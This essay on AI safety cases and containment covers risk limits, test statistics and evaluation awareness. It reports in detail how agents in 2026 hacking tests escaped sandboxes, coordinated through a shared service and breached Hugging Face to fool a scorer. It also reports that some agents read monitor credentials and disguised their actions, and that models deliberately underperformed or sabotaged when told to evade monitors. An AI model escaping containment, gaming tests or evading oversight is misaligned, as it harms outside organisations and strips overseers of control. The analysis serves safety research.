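Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. The main weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system to be judged safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger, partly because its writers assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

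A skeptical reviewer can reduce this problem. Google's reviewers work for Google, so they may know the systems well but also share the company's interest in a release. Anthropic's policy has better rules for outside reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company and must be likely to speak candidly. But the policy requires outside review only when Anthropic withholds important details from the public in a report on a model past its automated-research threshold, or when the trust asks for a review.

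### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in some older industries put numbers on acceptable risk. Under American and European rules for large passenger aircraft, a system failure that would cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

They reached this figure from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which gave all the systems on an aircraft a combined budget of one catastrophe in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the budget equally:

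1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large, early release of radiation. It also set a broader goal in 1986 that reactor accidents should raise a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from all other accidents by no more than 0.1%.

Engineers check that a new aircraft meets the limit by calculating the risk from the failure rates of its parts, because flying it for a billion hours would be impractical. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 flight hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation works only if the failures are independent. They were not at Fukushima in 2011, when a single tsunami knocked out the backup power for several reactors.

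Numerical safety limits are even harder to apply to software. Aviation regulators require more rigorous development and checking for the most critical software. They don't ask for the probability that a program contains a fatal error, because nobody has a credible way to calculate it. This precedent weighs against setting a numerical limit for AI, which is far less predictable than aircraft software.

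*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the structured methods common in nuclear safety and flight control are not yet widely used in AI, and lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among the problems that still need research. In 2024 Leonie Koessler and colleagues at GovAI proposed that companies set limits on risk, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths, and use them to choose capability thresholds. Companies would still base most release decisions on the capability thresholds, because estimates of risk are too unreliable.

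Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three students named this probability the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. Compton told an interviewer in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of the bomb igniting the atmosphere had exceeded about three in a million.

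Tegmark and the students had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games. From the results, they estimated that if the stronger system were rated 400 points higher on a scale like the one used for chess players, the best arrangement of overseers would succeed 52% of the time in the most favorable game and less often in the others. Tegmark put the Compton constant above 90%.

The comparison with the bomb is weaker than it looks. The physicists could use a theory of nuclear reactions to show that a burning atmosphere would lose energy faster than it produced it. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, later denied that anyone had calculated odds of three in a million. No similar theory predicts what a superintelligence would do, and a 52% success rate in a game doesn't translate directly into a chance of losing control of a real system. A company could therefore get almost any answer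 it wanted by choosing its assumptions.

Even a very rough estimate can be useful, though, when it is far from the limit. If the 90% estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 300 times Compton's limit. A company that calls a risk acceptable has already estimated it, at least implicitly. Writing down the number and the assumptions behind it would let other people find mistakes.

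### What 3,000 clean tests show

Testing seems like the natural way to get such numbers for AI. Suppose testers give a model 3,000 chances to do something dangerous, such as breaking out of its sandbox, and it never does. If *p* is the true probability of failure in each test, and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* tests is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that fails once in 1,000 tries would pass all 3,000 tests with probability 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. If a model passes them all, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. They can't say the rate is much lower than that, because a model that fails once in 10,000 tries would still have a 74% chance of passing every test.

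As a shortcut, the number of clean tests needed for 95% confidence is about three divided by the failure rate:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

These figures assume a perfect record. With one failure in 3,000 tests, the testers could rule out only rates above about 1 in 630.

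The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the danger arises. Suppose a company's agents have a million chances a year to cause a catastrophe, and no other safeguard would stop them. To match the nuclear benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year, the failure rate would have to be below 1 in 10 billion. Showing that by testing alone would take 30 billion tests without a failure.

OpenAI's tests of Astra included "honeypots", tempting opportunities to misbehave. The testers gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests when its production safeguards were off, but Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the announcement did not include the number of tests, so readers can't tell how close to zero Astra's true rate is. If there were 300 tests, for example,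 it could still be almost 1 in 100.

### When a model behaves differently in tests

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 tests are 30 scenarios with small changes of wording, they may be worth little more than 30 tests, which can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10. Attackers are another problem because they look for the unusual prompt that works and then use it repeatedly. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems in public use.

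The most serious problem is evaluation awareness. Imagine a model that recognizes 99% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 1 of every 100 situations that it takes to be real. Its chance of failing any given test is:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

This model has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The testers would then report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, even though the rate in real use was 1 in 100. Only about 30 of the tests would have measured anything relevant, and the testers wouldn't know which ones. If the model recognized every test, the testers would learn nothing about how it behaves outside testing, even from 3 million passed tests.

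According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the evaluation group Apollo Research found that one version of Claude mentioned being in a test so often that the results could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

A model can behave differently outside its tests without being deceptive, because good behavior on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave an example on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026. Around 2022, he and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, and it became fairly good at this. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

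Developers can combine several barriers, as engineers do. If a model attempts sabotage once in 10,000 opportunities and monitoring misses 1 attempt in 100, an attempt should go unnoticed only once in a million opportunities. But the two failures may not be independent, because a model capable of sabotage might also choose the moments when monitoring is weakest.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives some grounds for this worry. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. Without such instructions, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. These results suggest that the model had become both better behaved and harder to check, so OpenAI would be less likely to notice if its behavior got worse.

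For models that do much of a company's research, Anthropic recommends that developers consider the possibility that the models have manipulated much of the key evidence about their own safety. The standard is sensible, but it rules out a good deal of the evidence companies now rely on.

### Conditions for superintelligence

Irving thinks the companies' plans for superintelligence could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. All the evidence comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways, and Irving expects a significant change once models surpass the people supervising them. A serious failure of alignment might also be irreversible, whereas when an experiment produces a weak model, researchers notice and try again.

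Proposed conditions for superintelligence are stricter than the standards for current models, but no more precise. In November 2025, OpenAI set robust alignment and robust control as conditions for deploying superintelligence, and acknowledged that meeting them would take more technical work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists several arguments a company might make about misalignment, such as that the model has good values, is closely overseen or lacks access to anything important, but does not specify how many of them the company needs.

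One objection is that the condition covers only deployment, but a superintelligence could do great damage inside the company that built it. OpenAI's later conduct partly answers this objection. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes pausing some training for two weeks and requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

A harder problem is that OpenAI has never said what "robustly" means or who would decide. The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes close to describing a superintelligence in its highest tier for loss of control. A model in that tier is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, and so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably rule out its escaping human control. It is hard to see how anyone could claim to control such a model robustly. Yet the framework does not forbid its release, and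 applies the same test of acceptable residual risk to it as to every other model.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed in October 2025, calls for a ban on development as well as deployment. The ban would also take the decision away from companies, because lifting it would require scientific consensus and public support.

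Critics can reasonably ask how scientists could agree that a system is safe if nobody may build it. Irving's new research organization, Resolution, is working on one possible answer. It uses small experiments and mathematical models to reproduce problems that arise when an AI is more capable than its supervisors. Such work might show that a particular training method fails, which would be useful even without proof that another succeeds. If the research never produced enough evidence for a consensus, the ban would become permanent. Supporters could reply that a technology that might kill everyone should stay banned if nobody can show it is safe.

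The statement also doesn't specify which scientists count or how many must agree. An expert panel like the one behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could make that judgment, but no government has assigned it that task. Requiring public support is meant to give the people who would bear the risk a say in whether to take it, which a company's own risk-benefit judgment doesn't do. Public support doesn't establish safety, because a popular system can still be dangerous.

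Suleyman, Microsoft AI's chief executive, would rather change what companies build. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) proposes systems that focus on particular fields, have limited autonomy and always remain under human control. Its main example is a medical system that correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. Such a system could be superhuman at diagnosis and still fall far short of superintelligence in the usual sense. Much of Suleyman's proposal is therefore a way to get some of the benefits of superintelligence without building it.

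For anything more general, Suleyman wants containment to come before alignment. Otherwise, Suleyman wrote in a post on X quoted in *Microsoft AI CEO*, "alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely". The essay adds that every laboratory and government would have to maintain containment forever, because the system would keep improving. Suleyman admits to having met nobody with a reassuring answer about how to do this.

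Suleyman has faced this difficulty before. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), the interviewer suggested that his book called for containment while also arguing that it was, to some extent, impossible. Suleyman was then using "containment" more broadly, to mean the ability to slow or stop any technology at any stage.

Microsoft's plans also don't fully fit the proposal. One of Suleyman's three planned applications, an AI companion that would help everyone learn, work and feel supported, is not limited to a narrow field. The essay rejects the idea of a race, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the project as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in one. Suleyman concedes that less safe systems might develop faster. A forum post sharing the essay, *Towards Humanist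 Superintelligence*, anticipates accusations of "safety washing", or using talk of safety as publicity, but considers the essay an honest attempt to address the problem. Its author worries more that the slogan "humans matter more than AI" could become an excuse to ignore the welfare of digital minds.

Putting containment first has a practical advantage because developers can test a barrier by attacking it, even if they don't know the model's goals or whether it behaves differently when watched. But the attackers in these tests are people and existing models, and a barrier that stops them might not stop a more capable system.

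## Containing a model while it is trained and tested

To find out whether a model can break into well-defended computers, testers have to let it try, with some of the safeguards in the customer version turned off. If a filter blocked every attack, the test would not show what the model can do without it. That matters because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. A developer therefore gives its newest and least understood model its most dangerous tasks while the fewest safeguards are running. Isolation matters most during these tests because little else protects the outside world.

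### Which safeguards have to come off

A hacking test has to run without filters that block hacking, but it can still include an instruction to attack only one machine and a monitor that ends the run if the model attacks anything else. Until the summer of 2026, companies often left out the instruction and the monitor too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in the hacking tests that went wrong that July. OpenAI later measured how often models attacked computers outside the test, and found that the software and instructions its customers get could cut the rate more than 100-fold.

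Hacking tests also encourage habits that make a model hard to contain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that these tests favor persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. If one agent in 10,000 would look for a way out of its sandbox, a company that launches 30,000 agents should expect about three to try, and containment may fail if even one succeeds.

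### The layers and what they cost

Developers build containment from several layers, and each makes the model less useful or the research slower.

| Layer | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated workloads | Run the model's code on a separate virtual computer, so that damage stays there | Engineers have to adapt and check each kind of task |
| Network limits | Block the internet and the company's other systems | The model can't download software or look things up, so some tasks fail and tests become less realistic |
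| Restricted credentials | Give each task only the passwords and digital keys it needs | More administration, and tasks that break when a permission is missing |
| Monitoring | Searches the model's reasoning, commands and network traffic for dangerous behavior | Computing power, false alarms and staff to deal with them |
| Power to stop a run | Lets staff or software end a test | Lost results and delayed research, sometimes for a false alarm |

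The network limits are the hardest to keep strict. Programmers constantly install ready-made packages of code, and an agent that can't is much less useful. OpenAI compromised by cutting off direct internet access but letting agents fetch packages through Artifactory, a storage service it ran on its own network. Artifactory could reach the internet, and many agents shared the same credentials for it.

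This was convenient, but it weakened several layers of containment at once. Sandboxes that were supposed to be separate all had access to the same service, where one agent could leave something for another to find. The service was also a possible route to the outside, so a flaw in it could defeat more than one of OpenAI's safeguards.

### What OpenAI's agents were asked to do

The test at the center of the July 2026 incident was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI ran the test on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be very persistent and to work well with other agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

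Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox for another way to get a passing score.

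Reward hacking, in which a model looks for an unintended way to score well, is common in AI training. For example, a model might find the answers on a public website. If a model has strong hacking skills and can't solve a task honestly, the same habit can lead it to attack the systems around the test.

### The signs in May and June

The first signs appeared during training on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory, a storage service, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access around that time, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how significant the messages were.

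These leaks had a lasting effect because the model was still learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches, and training strengthens the ones that earn rewards. Some tasks were broken, but agents could still earn rewards on them by tampering with their environment. OpenAI's later review found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. A leaky sandbox is especially dangerous in training because a model rewarded for using a leak may learn to look for others.

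On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test. They saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. They may have been less worried because they expected a hacking test to produce activity that looks like hacking.

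The agents kept going for another week, until they overloaded Artifactory and crashed it late on 4 July. Staff then found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and canceled the agents' credentials. They closed the routes they had identified, rebuilt the service and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early the next day and had a new message board by evening.

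Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented what followed, because the unsuccessful repair of early July might just have happened a week earlier. The more serious mistake was to restart the tests after fixing particular flaws. By then, different people at OpenAI had seen the messages, the internet access and the break-in. Together, these showed that the agents would keep looking for a way out, so closing one route was unlikely to be enough.

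### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models, might have material about their test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. Between 8 and 13 July these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

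The attack relied on credentials that people had accidentally exposed online and on software flaws that Hugging Face had not known about. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also copied four private code repositories and some private data. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one isolated part of a server to having administrative access across several groups of machines. During the attack, they used a program that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud service, and an account on a service that OpenAI has not named.

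Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer, which they expected to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board.

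In many of their reasoning records, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unauthorized or unethical. A few agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 active during the main attack quickly joined it. One agent held back because Hugging Face was not its assigned target, then continued when another agent posted "GO". The agents treated messages from other agents as permission, so OpenAI's own message board weakened their restraint as well as their isolation.

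The July incident comes close to the small, fragile kind of rogue deployment that METR had judged plausible a few months earlier. OpenAI had launched the agents itself but did not know they were working together, and activity dropped sharply when many of their runs ended.

### Why detection took so long

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an OpenAI security alarm flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials. Investigators connected this to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

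The attack on Hugging Face had not set off that alarm. The agents had since returned to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a group of research computers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool. This is a serious weakness because an agent with a monitor's credentials might be able to interfere with the monitor.

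OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. It has released a detailed timeline, but Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI had told the agents to leave other systems alone. This matters because clear instructions are one of the easiest safeguards to put in place.

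### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. The review, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the review had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

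All four incidents took place in tests built by the same outside company, Irregular. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error in the environment had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of code, and 15 real systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
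- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its test, and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data.
- An internal research model broke into another company's system but stopped when it concluded that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Meta announced in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) quotes Irregular attributing this to the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed. A Google incident from May became public in September. The company's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during another Irregular test, in one case by guessing passwords, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked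 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini apparently took no information.

One supplier was involved in incidents at three major developers. When several developers use the same supplier, one mistake can affect all of them. Hiring outside testers still makes sense, partly because they can build more varied tests than a developer could alone.

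### An open door and a broken barrier

The agents at OpenAI got past an existing barrier by using flaws that nobody at the company knew about, whereas in a misconfigured test the barrier that people are relying on does not exist. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) draws the same distinction between OpenAI's case and the incidents at Meta and Anthropic.

Checking the connection before each test would probably have prevented the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents, but it wouldn't have revealed an unknown flaw in Artifactory. OpenAI's incident is much stronger evidence than the others about whether people can contain more capable systems, because going through an open connection doesn't show that a model could break through a closed one.

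An open connection let Mythos 5 out, but misconfiguration does not explain everything the models did. At first Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think that the systems they found were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its test and added clearer signs that its targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it generally continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

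The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a hacking test, which was its standard practice at the time. There was no network barrier to misconfigure or break, so the institute depended on the model to stay within the limits of the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

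### How often models go outside a weakened sandbox

Anthropic now measures this behavior directly. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models ordinary tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses. Something outside the sandbox, such as a file, would help the model finish its task. The researchers can see whether the model goes outside and what it does there.

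In tests of this kind, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but are much less likely than earlier models to misbehave once there. Mythos 5.2's lower rate of 3.1% therefore seems to measure how often it misuses what it finds outside, not how often it reaches outside. Even that rate would be high for a large company, because in 10,000 runs with a similar weakness and temptation, Mythos 5.2 would misuse something outside about 310 times.

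Simple measures can make models less likely to reach outside the sandbox. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, checking its actions before they ran, and giving it a way to report weaknesses. These measures reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. A reduction of that size would lower a rate of 30% to about 1.2%.

Evaluation awareness makes all of these rates less certain. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a result from Anthropic's broader behavioral tests of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the records, internal signs suggested that the model had recognized a test and that this had affected a significant choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or whether the change was for better or worse. Some of the apparent improvement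 since Mythos 5 could therefore come from better recognition of tests, though nobody has shown that it does.

Simulations of the earlier incidents have the same problem. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of Anthropic's simulations of one hacking test. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30% of the time, but only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, but Mythos 5 had written the same thing on the real internet, so their belief that they were in a simulation is not very reassuring.

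### Stricter isolation

OpenAI assumed that an agent will sometimes defeat one of the barriers, and designed its repairs so that a flaw in one service would no longer be enough to let an agent out. High-risk code must now run on isolated virtual machines behind two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the larger group of computers. Agents doing high-risk work are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service, and OpenAI has removed Artifactory from the environment where the incident began.

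In August, OpenAI reported that these changes had brought "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research, and many training and testing jobs were still waiting for new environments. OpenAI gave priority to work on safety and alignment. It applied its strictest controls to Astra and to all other work related to hacking.

Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It has since moved high-risk hacking tests to stronger sandboxes. It also asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of rules:

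- Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each one begins.
- Testers should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.
- They should confirm that the task can be solved.
- They should phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a clear rule even if the connection is open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to conclude that a real website is simulated.

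The rule about solvable tasks requires few resources and addresses one of the main causes of OpenAI's incident, but it will be hard to apply to the most difficult tests. If no person or model has solved a task, testers may not know whether it is impossible or merely beyond current models, and they need tasks of the second kind to detect a new level of ability.

### Monitoring and the 30-minute limit

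OpenAI's new monitoring uses simple detectors to examine a model's internal activity continuously as it produces text. If the detectors find something suspicious, they pass the case to more powerful AI systems, which read the model's available reasoning and check what it has done. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use.

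OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. For the most serious alarms, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

This changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June, the staff on call traced an alarm to agents that really were misusing the network, but let the run continue. Under the new rule, that finding should have led them to pause the run if the alarm counted as serious. The rule still depends on staff following it when a pause would ruin an expensive experiment.

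A one-hour response may also be too slow. It would have limited the damage when OpenAI's agents spread across several groups of Hugging Face machines in less than 13 hours, but a faster model might do much more within an hour. OpenAI is working toward automatic shutdowns for severe cases. Anthropic already has a classifier that can block an attempted escape before the command runs, then end the task and alert a person.

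OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is a lot for a company short of computing power, but being unable to run the tests at all would be far worse.

Monitoring during training has a less obvious drawback. A model that earns a lower reward whenever it sets off an alarm may learn to avoid the alarm while continuing the behavior that triggered it. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training to reduce this risk. It also reviews its training tasks, and in spring 2026 it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Fixing these should make monitoring easier, because the model will have fewer chances to learn that cheating earns a reward.

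### Whether the repairs work

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the next incident will be a harder test, because OpenAI had already studied this attack for weeks and knew its warning signs. An early alert also helps only if someone acts on it, as the events of June showed.

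Anthropic's tests of its own monitors had mixed results. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior seen in its incidents, and the system that checks actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also treated everything as simulated, as the model had claimed. Monitors that judge an action by its likely effects are harder to mislead in this way, if they can tell which systems are real.

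Monitors also need an accurate record of what an agent did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, developers should keep the logs where the agents can't reach them, which would be a fairly easy improvement.

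Nobody outside OpenAI has published an assessment of its repairs. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, but they investigated the agents' behavior, not the planned fixes. Anthropic searched recent tests run in its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

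Both companies now use their own models to search for weaknesses in their sandboxes. This is probably the best test available, and it can find flaws that human engineers would miss. But a company training a substantially stronger model has to build the sandbox before it has an equally strong model to test it with.

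## Whether a superintelligence could be contained at all

Nobody can yet test a sandbox against a superintelligence, so people have to argue from theory about whether any barrier would hold. That theory began before today's AI models, with computer scientists who wanted to stop ordinary programs from leaking data, and some of their conclusions still apply.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. For example, a company might use an outside firm's payroll software but not want that firm to learn its salaries. The program has to return an answer to the customer and pass nothing to anyone else. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

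A program can leak information in obvious ways, such as writing it to a file that the program's owner can read later. More subtly, it could encode information in its bill, since the owner gets a copy. It could also send a message to another program on the same computer by varying how heavily it uses the machine, which changes the other program's speed. Lampson called this last kind of route, which nobody designed to carry information, a covert channel.

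Total isolation would stop every leak, but Lampson considered it "quite impractical" because almost anything a program does involves the operating system. Under a looser rule, a confined program may use another program only if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. That trust can be misplaced, as it was in 2026 when OpenAI's agents got out through a shared storage service.

Lampson thought that someone could build a trustworthy operating system, but doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex one. A cheaper option is to accept some leakage and limit its speed. Suppose a channel carries one bit per second. A 128-bit cryptographic key would get out in about two minutes, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, would take about 500,000 years:

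1,000,000,000,000 × 16 bits ÷ 1 bit per second ≈ 507,000 years

A slow enough channel can therefore stop a model from copying itself out, though not from sending a short message.

Lampson's rules stop a program from leaking the customer's data to anyone else, but the customer still receives the program's output, which is a large part of the danger with a superintelligence. Lampson also noted that a program might do its job badly, but the customer would then at least have the wrong answers as evidence. People using a superintelligence might not be able to tell that an answer was wrong.

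### Putting an AI in a box

Researchers call the isolation of an advanced AI "boxing". *The leakproof singularity* (2009) reports on a talk in which the philosopher David Chalmers proposed developing AI inside simulated worlds that people would create and monitor. Chalmers thought simulated evolution was the most plausible route to an intelligence far beyond ours, and that a virtual world was the safest place to run it.

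By 2010 Chalmers had concluded that a leakproof simulated world was unattainable. An AI that nobody observes is useless, and observing it lets information out. If the AI knew enough about its observers, it could influence what they did, including whether they released it. Developers would therefore also have to keep out information about people, including clues in the design of the simulated world. Chalmers still favored virtual worlds for early systems, because people might be able to study these systems for a while before the systems could get out.

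Today's developers train models on huge amounts of human writing, so a model knows a great deal about people, computers and AI testing before it is put in a sandbox. They have therefore given up on containing a model by keeping information from it.

A more modest proposal is an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analyzed ways to control one in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested limiting the answers to yes or no. This greatly restricts what the AI can communicate, since 20 such answers carry only 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million messages (2^20). But the number of bits is a poor measure of the possible harm. If a government asks whether a vaccine is safe, a false "yes" could affect millions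 of people.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes boxing as one of several ways to limit what an AI can do, as distinct from shaping its goals. *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading guide to the book, summarizes the main methods and their problems.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Limits the AI's physical reach and the information that passes in and out | The AI has to interact with the world to be useful |
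| Incentives | Makes cooperation worthwhile, for example with rewards that people control | The AI may not trust people to deliver the reward |
| Stunting | Gives the AI slower hardware or less information | An AI weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful, and a strong one may infer a lot from very little |
| Tripwires | Test the AI without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a line | The AI may recognize the test |

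Companies already use versions of boxing and tripwires, including sandboxes, honeypots and automatic shutdowns. All four methods also depend on timing. In a 2014 article for the IEET, a technology think tank, John Danaher explains Bostrom's view that developers must have their controls in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterward it may be too powerful to restrain.

Some of Bostrom's readers thought the answer was simpler. The science writer Brian Clegg suggested pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. This would work if people knew in time that something was wrong and the AI was running only on computers they could reach. The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point during their attack on Hugging Face, but it didn't know they were responsible.

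### The AI-box role-plays

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, wanted to show that people would not make reliable guards. In two role-playing games, the second in July 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. Each conversation had to last at least two hours. Both gatekeepers let the AI out, although Yudkowsky had offered the first $10 and the second $20 to hold out.

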